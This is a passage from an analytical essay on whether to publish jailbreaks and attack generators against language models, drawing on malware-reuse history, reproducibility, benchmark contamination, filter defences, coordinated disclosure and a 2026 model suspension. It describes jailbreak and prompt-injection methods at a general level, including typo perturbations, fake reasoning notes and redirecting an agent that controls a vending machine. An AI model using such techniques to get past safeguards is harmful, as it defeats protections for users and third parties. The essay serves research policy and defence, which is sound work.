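Litvak told The Daily Swig (*Malware cartographers offer their insights*, 2020) that he checked 80 open-source projects against a database of malware that security companies had attributed to particular groups, and added 29 script-based tools from the companies' reports. Because attackers often compile borrowed code into larger programs, he wrote software that compiled the published libraries in many different ways and searched the malware for the resulting patterns.

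Litvak found that attackers of every skill level reused published tools. Some groups pasted in code they barely understood and forgot to remove text that gave them away. More capable criminals adapted the tools to their needs, and the most sophisticated groups, many of them working for governments, combined them with their own. Attackers most often took code for hiding a program in a computer's memory or controlling a computer remotely. Litvak particularly doubted the benefits of publishing complete remote-control tools, since they give an intruder nearly everything needed for the next break-in.

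Recorded Future (2021), a company that tracks hacking groups, linked nearly all the offensive tools it detected in its 2020 data to state-backed groups or high-end financial criminals. It noted that the tools are easy to get, easy to use and hard to trace to a particular user. It listed the espionage group Turla among the users of Metasploit, and at least four groups as users of Cobalt Strike.

Published tools also help people who could have built their own. The hacking group Turla could surely have written its own tool, but it used Metasploit for the first stage of its break-ins because so many others use it too. If a break-in failed, the victim found only traces of a common tool and could not tell who had used it. Jailbreaks may offer similar cover, because someone who starts with a famous jailbreak looks to the developer like any of the thousands of hobbyists who try it.

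Reusing published code can also expose attackers. Intezer searched for programs containing one popular open-source library and found many of the Lazarus group's tools, which security products had almost entirely missed. Publishing the library therefore gave these attackers working code, but it also helped defenders find their tools. Litvak did not compare either effect with what would have happened without publication, and he said that hard data on the benefits was still missing.

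Cobalt Strike is a commercial product that requires a paid licence. MITRE ATT&CK's *Obtain Capabilities* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, notes that intruders may steal software and licences or crack trial versions instead of paying. Charging for a tool evidently doesn't stop determined attackers from getting it, though it may deter some others.

Attackers have also used published hacking tools alongside AI. The May 2026 version of the MITRE ATT&CK entry lists what it calls an AI-assisted break-in at Mexican government systems, in which the intruder used publicly available tools, some of them open source. This case doesn't show that published jailbreaks contributed to the attack.

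### How far the comparison holds for jailbreaks

Judging by the history of hacking tools, malicious users will very likely use effective attacks on AI models even if researchers wrote them. That history is a less reliable basis for estimating the resulting harm, because software flaws and jailbreaks differ in several important ways.

A good software patch removes a particular flaw, so every exploit that relies on that flaw fails, even if its author rewrites it. Developers usually can't fix a jailbreak so precisely. Shen and colleagues retested their prompts on a version of GPT-3.5 from November 2023 and found that the average success rate of the popular ones had dropped from 68.5% to 10%. The model now refused many of the blocked prompts even when the question was what one plus one is, which suggests that OpenAI had added a safeguard against the prompts' wording. When the researchers introduced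 typing errors into 5% of the words, the success rate of the best prompt rose from 48% to 78%, so the safeguard had not removed the underlying weakness.

A company that runs its own model can change it for all users at once, whereas a software patch protects only those who install it. In Kenna Security's data, organisations took about 22 days to fix half the flaws in Google and Microsoft products but around 900 days for Linux and SAP. The operator of a hosted model can also monitor jailbreak attempts, suspend accounts or withdraw the model, as OpenAI did when it retired the models behind three of the criminal services. The developer of an open-weight model can't do any of this.

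A successful exploit can also give an intruder immediate control of a machine, whereas a successful jailbreak usually gives its user only text, which the user still has to turn into harm. This step can fail, and none of Lin and colleagues' 22 compiled programs worked on the software they were meant to attack. Better models reduce this problem, but a person who gets accurate instructions for making a weapon still needs materials and some skill. An increase in attack activity like the one Kenna Security measured would therefore probably cause less harm if the attacks were jailbreaks of chatbots.

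Prompt injections against AI agents resemble software exploits much more closely than chatbot jailbreaks do. An agent may be able to read private files, send messages or spend money, so an attacker who redirects it gets those powers without further work, as GPT-Red did with the vending machine at OpenAI's office. Developers of an attack generator aimed at agents therefore have more reason to take the history of Metasploit and other exploit code seriously than people who publish chatbot jailbreaks do.

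Reuse of jailbreaks will also be harder to measure than the code reuse Litvak studied. Malware leaves files on the victim's computer, which outsiders can compare with published code. A jailbreak leaves traces mainly in the developer's logs, and if the attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer, only the attacker can see them. When an attacker injects instructions into an agent's input, the victim may still have the email or web page that carried them, so a study like Litvak's could at least start there.

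## What reproducibility requires, and what conferences ask of authors

People who publish attacks on AI models often say that other researchers need the material to check their results. That is the first premise of the argument for release, and it is truer of some kinds of checking than of others. "Reproducibility" covers at least three aims:

- Rerunning an attack means repeating the experiment to see whether it gives roughly the same success rate.
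- Comparing attacks means running several of them under the same conditions to find out which is strongest.
- Auditing a claim means going through the original records to see whether the reported successes were real.

| Aim | What it needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning | Search code, any attacker weights, settings, judge, the same version of the target | The prompts that worked the first time |
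| Comparing | A version of every attack that runs, one set of harmful requests, one judge, equal numbers of attempts | Prompts and responses from the original experiments |
| Auditing | Prompts, responses, the judge's verdicts | Search code and attacker weights |

(A hand-written template is an exception, because the prompt is the whole attack and nobody can rerun it without the text.)

An audit checks one past experiment, so a few trusted people can do it once, in confidence, and publish their findings. OpenAI could have had GPT-Red's 84% figure audited by showing outsiders the logs. But researchers have to repeat a comparison whenever a new attack or model appears, so many of them need something they can run.

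An attack rebuilt from its paper is often too inaccurate to use in a comparison. The attacks that Fang and colleagues' system rebuilt missed the published success rates by 5.7 points on average. Someone who wants to misuse a model would hardly notice, but a researcher testing whether a new attack is five points better than an old one can't use a baseline with an error that large. So if an attack is simple enough to rebuild, withholding its code may hinder other researchers more than it hinders malicious users.

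### How one attack can score 20% or 68%

Besides the judge and the number of attempts, a reported success rate depends on how the target model generates text. Models normally generate each word partly at random, so the same prompt can get different replies. Researchers can often switch this randomness off so that the model gives more or less the same reply every time.

Suppose a team tries one jailbreak template with 100 harmful requests. With randomness on, it works 80% of the time on 20 easy requests, 10% of the time on 40 harder ones, and never on the other 40. With randomness off, it works on the 20 easy requests and fails on the rest. If the team allows ten tries per request with randomness on, and counts a request as broken after a single success, the number of broken requests is about

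$$20\,(1-0.2^{10}) + 40\,(1-0.9^{10}) \approx 20 + 26 = 46$$

Now suppose that a second team uses a slightly worse judge, which mistakes 5% of failed replies for successes, independently each time.

| Settings (invented example) | Accurate judge | Judge that passes 5% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness off, any number of tries | 20% | 24% |
| Randomness on, one try | 20% | 24% |
| Randomness on, ten tries | 46% | 68% |

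The attack and the target are the same throughout. The judge's mistakes add four points with one try and 22 with ten, because each extra try gives the judge another chance to be wrong. If another team reports 50% for its own attack without describing its set-up, readers can't tell which attack is better.

Published figures do differ in this way. JailbreakBench reports that the string-searching attack GCG worked on Vicuna 80% of the time. *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports 92%. That paper used a different list of harmful requests, which may explain the gap, but the judge or the settings might also explain it.

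The position paper *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) lists smaller details that can make results hard to compare even when the model, requests and attack are the same, such as the hidden formatting around a user's message, rounding of the model's weights to save memory, and the version of the software library. Many teams also use a commercial model as the judge, and its developer may change it between papers. Few papers have room to describe all this, which is a good reason to publish the code.

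Even complete code can't reproduce an attack on a model that is no longer available. A company can update or retire a closed model at any time, and outsiders can't see what it changed. Schwinn and colleagues recommend that academics work mainly on open-weight models, and that companies offer researchers unchanging versions of closed ones for a guaranteed period. Because downloaded copies of an open-weight model never change, an attack on one is easy to reproduce, but it also keeps working for anyone who wants to misuse the model.

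They also suggest a test that avoids much of the danger. A developer could train a model to keep a harmless secret, such as a made-up key, and researchers could measure how often their attacks extract it. They could check the answer without a judge, and publishing the responses would harm nobody. The attack code could still be dangerous if it worked equally well on real safeguards. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that simplified tests in general may miss the attacks that matter. People have broken leading models with simple rewordings that no automated attack had found.

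### Test sets that stop measuring anything

Publishing the attacks has a serious drawback for comparisons. Once a test set is public, developers can train on it, and a model may then pass the test without having become much safer. This is called contamination, and it can happen by accident, since training data collected from the web may include the test.

Testing a model only on archived attacks can make it look safer than it is. A tester who had only the archives that Samvelyan and colleagues held back would have concluded that their retrained Llama 2 was almost perfectly safe, but a new search still found many attacks that worked.

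A published archive is supposed to help defenders, who can train on it, and researchers, who can test with it. But every developer who trains on the archive makes it less useful as a test, so a team arguing for release shouldn't simply add the two benefits together.

Within about a year, public attacks seem to lose most of their value as tests of the newest closed models. This happened to JailbreakBench's GCG strings, the popular jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected, and the 2025 competition attacks that OpenAI tried on GPT-5.6.

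A fall like this doesn't show whether the model has become harder to attack or has only learned to recognise the old prompts, so it takes new attacks to find out. A few typing errors made Shen and colleagues' best prompt work again, so much of that improvement was superficial. GPT-5.6's improvement looks more solid, since GPT-Red's live attacks rarely worked either.

Defence papers can have a milder version of the same problem. Mo and colleagues designed a short text that a developer adds to every prompt to make the model more resistant to attacks. They tuned it on 25 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public list, and tested it on requests from the same list. On Vicuna, the average success rate of five attacks fell from 70.8% to 1.8%. The defence also worked against types of attack it wasn't tuned on, but a test on one list can't show how well it works on other kinds of request.

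### Regenerating the prompts

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, try to keep the advantages of a shared test set without letting it go stale. Their method, JBDistill, works as follows:

1. Start with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark.
2. Run existing attack programs on four small open-weight models to turn the requests into a large pool of jailbreaks.
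3. Try the jailbreaks on all four models and keep 500 that work on as many of them as possible.
4. Use those 500 prompts to test other models, including larger and closed ones.

The researchers test every model on the same prompts, so the comparison is fair. When the prompts become outdated, the researchers can repeat the process with newer attacks and models to produce another edition.

JBDistill's best edition succeeded 81.8% of the time on average across ten test models, compared with 18.4% for HarmBench. That gap exaggerates the benefit, since the HarmBench prompts appear to be plain requests without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks in WildJailbreak are a fairer comparison, and they succeeded 63.2% of the time. Choosing 500 prompts at random from JBDistill's pool gave 53.1%, so the selection step accounts for almost 29 points.

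A higher success rate doesn't always make a better test. If every prompt worked on every model, the test couldn't distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one. Zhang and colleagues counted two models as separated if the 95% confidence intervals of their scores didn't overlap. The edition with a success rate of 81.8% separated 71% of the pairs and left out more than a fifth of the original requests. An edition that chose the best prompts for each request had a success rate of 73.3%, but separated 84% of the pairs and covered every request.

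New editions may not prevent contamination for long if the program is public, because a developer could run it many times and train on the results. The three archives that Samvelyan and colleagues kept out of training were in effect new editions from the same program, and the trained model resisted nearly all the attacks in them. The protection comes from adding attacks and models that developers haven't prepared for.

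JBDistill picks the jailbreaks that work on the most models. A malicious user would want the same ones, because they are the most likely to work on a model nobody has tried yet. Rerunning the process makes the test more informative, but it also makes the file of prompts more dangerous.

### Whether most jailbreak papers are worth reproducing

In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), an essay for ICLR Blogposts, Javier Rando argues that most new jailbreak papers teach the field very little. He compares them to the competition for slightly higher scores on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. Researchers already know that role play and encoded text can get past a model's refusals, so another fictional scenario or code isn't a discovery. A small change that revives a patched attack isn't one either, because they also know that patches leave the underlying weakness in place.

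Rando would like researchers to attack defences that are supposed to be robust, or to study new kinds of system, such as agents and models that take in images. He points out that people still test robustness with the original GCG and mostly ignore its slightly improved successors.

He also records three replies from colleagues, with his own answers:

- Researchers are poor judges of their own work's importance, so reviewers should share the job. He agrees, but still thinks a written list of questions helps people to reflect.
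- Incremental papers bring people into the field and build up knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. He largely agrees, but thinks those people would usually achieve more on a less crowded problem.
- Systems are in fact becoming more robust. He accepts this, but puts most of it down to closed products with many layers of protection, and says that every system can still be broken somehow.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 support both sides of the preceding argument, because the model resists old attacks but GPT-Red still occasionally succeeds against it.

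If Rando is right, the scientific case for releasing every new attack is weak. A field that compares its defences against a few standard attacks needs good public code for those attacks, but not an archive from each new paper. Releasing the minor variants may do little harm, since an attack that adds little to science probably adds little to a malicious user's options either. The papers Rando does want, on new weaknesses in well-defended systems, are a harder problem because they are the most useful to both researchers and malicious users.

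Schwinn and colleagues want reviewers to discourage the use of attacks that have no open-source implementation. That would improve comparisons but also pressure teams to publish code they might otherwise have withheld.

### The rules at security conferences

USENIX, a computing association, runs one of the leading conferences on computer security. For 2026, it required every paper to have two appendices. In one, authors had to discuss ethics, normally by working out whom the research might affect and how. In the other, they had to list the artifacts needed to evaluate the paper, such as code and datasets, and say where reviewers could get them. They could leave out an artifact if they explained why, and one acceptable reason was to stop people from misusing an attack before defences were in place.

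Under USENIX's 2026 artifact rules, a team that called its material too dangerous to share had to convince reviewers. If it failed, it had to share the material or lose the paper. A team could put sensitive artifacts in a repository that gives access on request, as long as everything else was public. Personal websites and GitHub weren't allowed because the conference wanted permanent storage. Permanent storage is good for science, but it makes it hard for a team to change its mind about sharing an archive of working jailbreaks.

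In its preliminary call for papers for 2027, USENIX strongly encourages an ethics appendix but no longer requires one, while the open science appendix remains compulsory. Reviewers will still consider ethics and can reject a paper over it. Authors may keep artifacts private because of "adversarial risk", a broader exception than in 2026. The 2026 wording suggested that secrecy should end once defences exist, which might take weeks for a closed model and might never happen for downloaded copies of an open one.

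The 2027 call also asks authors, where possible, to give reviewers confidential access to artifacts they don't intend to publish. Reviewers can then audit the artifacts without a public release, but this doesn't help a researcher who wants to run a comparison a year later.

Suppose two teams submit similar attacker models for 2027. One releases everything, so it has to provide links but may not have to write about ethics unless a reviewer asks. The other is more cautious and withholds the weights, so it has to justify that in the paper. Asking for more explanation from teams that withhold material is sensible for most security research, since work is harder to check without the code, but it suits attacker models badly.

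Other security conferences put less weight on sharing and vary widely on ethics. *Recognition Without Mitigation*, by Happe and Cito, compared the 2026 ethics rules of six conferences. All six reserved the right to reject papers on ethical grounds, but only USENIX and IEEE S&P required a separate ethics section in every paper. Only USENIX required all authors to explain how they had reduced possible harms or list the risks that remained. None of the six required every paper to discuss misuse. Four had rules on coordinated disclosure for authors who find a vulnerability.

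USENIX's 2026 policy has had some influence beyond its own conference. ACM CCS refers authors to it for guidance in its 2026 sample paper, and adds that approval from a university ethics board is neither always necessary nor always enough. In lecture slides on this kind of analysis, the University of Edinburgh tells students to justify the decision to do the research separately from the decision to publish it. This distinction is useful for a jailbreak archive, because collecting the prompts may be justified even when posting them is not.

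NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, accepted the Rainbow Teaming paper in 2024 although its developers withheld their code and data. So at that time, a team could withhold its main artifacts if it explained why in the conference's checklist.

### What researchers do in practice

Two groups have audited how researchers in neighbouring fields handle ethics and release. Neither sample consists of papers on attacker models or jailbreak archives.

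Happe and Cito reviewed 54 papers on AI agents that break into computers. They found 35 by searching a database of publications in June 2026 and 19 more by following citations to two early papers, one of them their own. One researcher scored each paper on eleven points, such as whether it mentions misuse and whether its code is public. Two language models repeated the scoring, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement.

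*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the subject because it studies attacks on language models and defences against them. It covers 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024, taken from the main archive for research on language technology. Most deal with older models such as BERT, which classifies text and doesn't chat, so few of the attacks resemble a modern jailbreak.

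| | Happe and Cito: 54 papers | Lent and colleagues: 80 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI agents that attack computers | Attacks on language models, and defences |
| No discussion of ethics | 31% | 51% |
| Possible misuse mentioned | 57% | 37% |
| Concrete step against misuse | 15% | Not measured |
| Developer told of a weakness in its model | None of the 9 papers that bypassed a model's safeguards | None of the 80 reported coordinated disclosure |
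| Code public | 39% | 64% |

Happe and Cito's main finding is the gap between 57% and 15%. They counted a step as concrete if the researchers disclosed a weakness, restricted access for security reasons, or gave defenders advice specific to AI attackers. If general advice such as "keep systems patched" also counts, the 15% figure rises to 33%.

The 15% is probably too low as a measure of what researchers did. Only 7% said they had withheld or restricted their code for security reasons, but another 43% didn't mention whether it was available, and some of them may have kept it private out of caution. Happe and Cito calculated a generous upper limit of 70% by counting every such omission as a safeguard and including general advice. The true figure is presumably somewhere between 15% and 70%, though researchers could just as easily have left out any mention of their code because they hadn't tidied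 it up.

By contrast, 91% of the papers described precautions that protected the experiment, such as running the agent on an isolated network. Those precautions don't prevent misuse once somebody else has downloaded the agent.

Teams that published code or prompts mentioned misuse more often than the others (70% against 44%) and were more likely to report some countermeasure, counting general advice as one (41% against 26%). They don't seem to have been more careless, but the counts are small, and a team that publishes its code may expect more questions about it.

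Nine teams got their hacking agent to work by bypassing a language model's refusals, and none of them reported telling the model's developer about the jailbreak. Happe and Cito think researchers in this field regard such a bypass as a by-product, not as a vulnerability in its own right. Three other teams did contact developers, but about dangerous abilities they had observed.

The lack of disclosure in Lent and colleagues' sample is easier to excuse. Many of the targets were models the researchers had trained themselves, or old models that nobody maintained. Lent and colleagues add that reporting weaknesses takes personal contact with each developer, while reviewers encourage researchers to test as many models as they can. They still recommend trying to notify developers, and suggest doing so 60 to 90 days before publication.

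The two audits treat public code in almost opposite ways. Lent and colleagues see the 36% of papers without usable code as a failing, because overworked defenders, unlike attackers, won't find the time to rebuild an attack. Happe and Cito see the 39% of agents with public code as tools that any criminal can now download. Lent and colleagues allow exceptions, but ask researchers who decide their code is too dangerous to share to consider whether they should publish the attack at all.

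Happe and Cito doubt that the 2026 rules will change much, because a team can satisfy most of them by describing possible harms without trying to reduce them. They want conferences to ask explicitly about the conditions of release and about help for defenders.

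## Whether defenders gain more than attackers from publication

Everyone can read a published attack on the same day, but people differ in what they can do with it. Supporters of open release expect defenders to gain the most. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out when that is likely to be true. They were writing about AI research in general, almost three years before ChatGPT came out, but their questions suit jailbreaks well:

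- Would attackers or defenders have had the knowledge anyway? Publication gives nothing to people who already know about the attack or would soon have found it.
- Can they use it? They may lack the skill, time or computing power.
- Does an adequate fix exist? Without one, defenders learn about a danger they can't do much to reduce.
- Can the fix reach the systems that need it?

The people best able to use a finding are also the most likely to have discovered it already. Among attackers, publication therefore most helps those with moderate skill, who can apply a new attack but couldn't have found it themselves.

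Shevlane and Dafoe think AI researchers have borrowed too much from an older debate about software flaws. Disclosing a software flaw often favours defence, since the software maker can usually write a patch and send it to everyone. They argue that nobody should assume that publishing AI research does the same.

### Who lacks attacks of their own

Large developers can do the most with a new attack, but they usually need it least because they can make their own training material. OpenAI used GPT-Red to harden GPT-5.6. Anthropic's 2025 paper on Constitutional Classifiers, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, describes filters that learn from artificial examples. Anthropic generates these examples from written rules about permitted and forbidden content, so it can respond to a new threat by changing the rules. Such a company may still miss a kind of attack that nobody there has thought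 of, but outsiders could report it by private email as effectively as through a public archive, provided somebody at the company reads the email.

A small company that has built a customer-service agent on another company's model probably has no red team and can't retrain the model, but it can put a filter in front of the model or limit what the agent can do. Published attacks may be the only examples it ever gets, and WildJailbreak has shown that they can make good training data. But the company's staff have to find time to use them, and attackers can act quickly. Rapid7, a security company cited by Lent and colleagues, reported that attackers used more than half of the most widely exploited software flaws within a day of disclosure.

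How much publication helps people who run open-weight models depends on the type of attack. A company whose downloaded model reads customers' emails would be the victim of a prompt injection, so it has reason to install a filter when one is published. With a jailbreak, the person running the model may be the attacker, who won't install a filter against their own requests. Among defenders, publishing a jailbreak of an open-weight model therefore helps only those who offer the model to others and want it to keep refusing harmful requests.

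Academics, who don't have large stocks of strong attacks or products to protect, gain by working out why attacks succeed. Willison describes a 2026 study, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, in which Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell examined attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning notes, as GPT-Red's "fake chain-of-thought" attacks do. Changes of style that a human reader would barely notice cut the attacks' average success from 61% to 10%. This result is useful to anyone designing a defence, but the researchers expect new attacks to keep replacing blocked ones until models can really tell whose text they are reading. Academic findings also protect people only once a developer acts on them.

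The defenders who most lack attacks are small companies and academics, and neither group can fix the models that most people use.

### Blocking a kind of jailbreak from one example

Some of the best evidence that attack samples help defenders dates from 2024. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, took it for granted that some jailbreaks will always get through, and asked how well a developer could block them after seeing only a few. The best of the five methods they tried goes like this:

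1. The developer notices a jailbreak that has worked.
2. A language model summarises the strategy behind it and writes many similar prompts about other harmful requests.
3. The developer trains a filter on these variants, together with harmless prompts from real users.
4. The filter checks each new prompt before the main model sees it.

The researchers tested this on three models with six jailbreak strategies, and gave the filter one example of each strategy. New attacks of the same kind became more than 240 times less likely to succeed. Altered versions, such as ones with a further layer of disguise, became more than 15 times less likely to succeed. At those rates, a jailbreak that used to work 60% of the time would work about 0.25% of the time, and an altered version would go from 60% to 4%. The filter refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before.

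When the researchers trained the filter on the original examples alone, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average. Adding variants to the training data, from 1,000 attempts per strategy, reduced the rate to about 1.3%.

These results support sharing attacks with defenders but not publishing large archives. If one example of a strategy is enough to block most uses of it, a defender needs a varied sample rather than thousands of prompts built on the same few ideas, and could get that sample privately.

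Peng and colleagues write that for the approach to work outside the laboratory, the developer has to notice a jailbreak soon after somebody uses it and be able to update the filter quickly. The damage from each successful jailbreak also has to be small, because blocking the second attempt doesn't help much if the first was catastrophic. The researchers add that attackers who know how the system responds might design jailbreaks around it. Their experiment didn't test this, since they had prepared the altered attacks in advance and nobody was trying to beat the new filter.

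### Defences that passed fixed tests and then failed

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but most failed more than 90% of the time against the adapted attacks.

Defences that rely on training against known attacks did badly. One model trained to resist prompt injections let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but 96% of adaptive ones. A defence against jailbreaks failed every time. Of four filters, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71% of the time. The same study included a competition with over 500 participants. On one set of tests attempted by both people and an automated search, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the people collectively succeeded every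 time.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and in some tests the attackers could see how confident a filter was in its verdict, which a company would normally keep secret. Few malicious users have such advantages. The researchers accept that filters still have some practical value because they stop unsophisticated attackers.

On this evidence, a filter trained on a jailbreak archive can stop people who copy jailbreaks from it, and some who make small changes, but it won't stop a determined expert. The people who copy are also the ones who gain most from the archive, so publishing it protects defenders mainly against the people it helps most. If a system's owner doesn't train a filter, only attackers gain from publication.

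Publishing an archive of jailbreaks adds less risk if the attackers who use it would have found the same prompts elsewhere, for example on a forum that defenders don't read. In that case, defenders can learn from the published copy about attacks they already face. WildTeaming's tactics came from real users' chats, so its archive probably helps defenders more than a collection of attacks that only researchers had thought of.

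### Generators or archives

Nasr and colleagues conclude that nobody should call a defence robust if its developers have tested it only on a fixed set of attacks. They acknowledge that their attack program could be misused, but believe that keeping the work private would be more dangerous, because developers without good public testing tools would deploy defences that only seem to work. Several of them work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so they could have kept the methods in-house.

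This favours releasing generators over archives, at least for testing and perhaps for training as well. In earlier research on image-recognition systems, training gave real robustness only when the attacks kept adapting to the model as it learned, and then only against the types of attack used. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 in a similar way. This kind of training needs a generator because an archive can't adapt.

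However, a generator doesn't make its user an adaptive attacker. Nasr and colleagues complain that many teams run a standard attack program unchanged on a new defence and report success when the attack fails. A proper test requires someone who understands the defence well enough to adjust the attack. A small company with no red team lacks such a person, so it would get more from a few good examples and a filter. The most skilled developers can build their own generators. Academics and specialist security companies are therefore the defenders who gain most from a public one.

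Attackers with similar skills also gain, and a generator helps them for longer than an archive would because they can run it again after each patch. When a new generator is only slightly better than the free toolkits, attackers gain little extra, and releasing it probably helps defence on balance. It would be hard to argue that releasing GPT-Red would help defence on balance, because it kept finding attacks on difficult targets after an ordinary model had stalled.

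### Why coordinated disclosure fits jailbreaks badly

In computer security, people who find a flaw normally practise coordinated disclosure. As Lent and colleagues explain, the finder reports the flaw to the software's maker before publishing, and often agrees a publication date with them. The published details include advice on how to fix the problem or limit the damage. Ideally, most users can already repair the flaw by the time the public and attackers learn about it.

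Coordinated disclosure relies on having one responsible company and one flaw to repair. A developer can usually block particular wordings of a jailbreak, but the underlying weakness remains. An attack that transfers also affects models the finder never tested and products the finder has never heard of.

Even a successful fix may not last. Polyakov and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Involuntary In-Context Learning*, tested one kind of jailbreak on ten OpenAI models. It never worked on six of them, and it succeeded in no more than about 15% of attempts on any of the other four. GPT-5.1 was vulnerable, GPT-5.2 was not, and GPT-5.4 was vulnerable again. The strongest version of the attack succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 24% of attempts on HarmBench, and in all 50 attempts on five requests that the researchers had chosen themselves. An attack can also start working only when models improve. Rivasseau (2026),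 in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, describes a jailbreak that failed on GPT-4 because the model wasn't capable enough to follow it, so anyone who reported it then could not have demonstrated it.

Nobody can patch downloaded copies of open-weight models. Lent and colleagues discuss a similar thought experiment, in which researchers discover a flaw in a medical implant whose maker has gone out of business. If the researchers publish, patients can decide what to do, but no repair is available and attackers also learn about the flaw. Users of an old open-weight model are better off because they can switch to another model, but malicious users can keep the old one.

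The following example shows how far advance notice can reduce the exposure window, which is the time during which an attacker knows about a jailbreak and the system has no protection against it. Suppose a researcher has a jailbreak ready to publish on 1 March. The developer of a hosted model needs 20 days to block it after hearing about it. A small company's product is also vulnerable, but the researcher doesn't know the company exists, so the company hears about the jailbreak only on publication and then takes 45 days to add a filter.

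| Exposure window (all dates invented) | Published 1 March, no notice | Notice 1 March, published 30 May | Notice 1 March, published 30 May, but a criminal finds the jailbreak on 1 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | 20 days | None | None |
| Small company's product | 45 days | 45 days | 104 days |
| Downloaded open-weight copies | From 1 March, with no end | From 30 May, with no end | From 1 April, with no end |

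Notice fully protects the hosted model if its developer acts on it, but it only moves the small company's 45 days of exposure from spring to summer. If a criminal finds the jailbreak independently, the company does worse than if the researcher had published at once, because it spends April and May exposed without knowing it. Only one criminal has the jailbreak during those 59 days, so they are less dangerous than the same number of days after publication. If the hosted model's developer ignores the notice, it starts work on 30 May and has the same 20-day window as it would have had without notice.

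### What happens to reports

Many AI companies have no process for receiving reports of flaws. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for disclosure policies, including bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws), at 264 companies that sell AI products. They found no policy or reporting channel at 96 of them. Only 48 mentioned flaws specific to AI.

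Even companies that address AI flaws often don't accept reports of jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues found that companies accept reports of prompt injection in 71% of cases and reports of jailbreaks in 27%. These percentages must refer to the few policies that discuss AI flaws. If the 27% is a share of all 48 such policies, then about 13 of the 264 companies accept reports of jailbreaks. The difference makes some sense from a company's point of view. A prompt injection that steals a customer's file is a security breach by any ordinary definition, while a jailbreak may just give a user text they asked for.

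The sample makes the situation look worse than it is for the best-known models, because it includes many companies that sell data tools or applications. The 46 companies with the clearest rules on AI reports were typically model developers, which are the companies a researcher with a jailbreak will most often want to reach.

Rivasseau tried to reach three of them in 2026, with mixed results:

| Company | What Rivasseau did | Response |
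|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Wrote to its user-safety address in April and again on 20 May, then to individual researchers | No meaningful feedback from the address; one researcher replied and promised to pass the report on |
| Google | Sent two reports through Gemini's reporting function on 20 May | None |
| OpenAI | Filled in a form on 20 May | Replies within days; support staff passed the findings to the responsible teams |

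This is one person's experience, and a company may act on a report without answering it. But a finder who hears nothing can't tell whether a fix is coming, and so can't choose a sensible publication date. The experience also undermines the idea that large developers can learn everything they need from private messages, and publication may sometimes be the only way to get their attention.

Rivasseau wrote that the findings would stay unpublished "for now" to give the companies time. But the paper went online in September with that sentence still in it, perhaps left over from an earlier draft. By then the companies had already received more than the 60 to 90 days that Lent and colleagues suggest, so the timing seems fair, even if the wording is confusing.

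Other teams have waited less. Wang and colleagues posted their attack templates before the disclosure process was over. Giving notice this way protects users only if the fix arrives before attackers find the templates. Polyakov and Kuznetsov, who work for the security company Adversa AI, shortened and partly redacted the harmful answers they got from GPT-5.4 and offer the full ones on request for legitimate research. But they printed complete attack prompts, so the redactions protect the public only from the answers to a few test questions, and any reader can use the prompts to ask others.

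### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a report of a jailbreak led to the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released only days earlier with strict safeguards on cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. It came from the Department of Commerce, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, and was an export control, a rule that restricts what foreigners may obtain. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Willison, whose program checked access every minute,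 lost it at 9:59 pm.

The government cited national security, and Anthropic says the letter gave no details. The company understood that someone had told the government about a way to jailbreak Fable 5, but it doesn't name that person or group. Officials described the evidence to Anthropic verbally, and the company also reviewed a written report that it believed was the basis for the order. The finding therefore seems to have reached Anthropic through the government, whereas in coordinated disclosure the developer would normally hear first.

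Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and co-authored international standards on vulnerability disclosure, and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic, in a passage that Willison reproduces, that Anthropic isn't paying her. By her account, the researchers gave several Claude models open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then turned its output, by hand and in several steps, into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

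In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris argues that the restriction hurt defenders without impeding attackers. Defenders need a model that can find a flaw, fix it and test the fix, and she doesn't think a developer can remove that ability without making the model worse at repairing software. The government has some reason to worry, because a script that tests a repair may also show how to break into a system that hasn't been repaired. Whether this mattered depends on how much Fable 5 added to what attackers could already do. Anthropic says that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. If so, taking Fable 5 offline barely hindered attackers, but it suddenly deprived defenders of a tool they had built their work around.

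These details come from Anthropic and an expert to whom it gave the report, so they represent one side of the dispute. But others shared Moussouris's view. CyberScoop reports that dozens of security experts signed an open letter the following Monday asking the administration to lift the controls. Senator Warner questioned whether objective security concerns were behind the decision, given the administration's open hostility to Anthropic.

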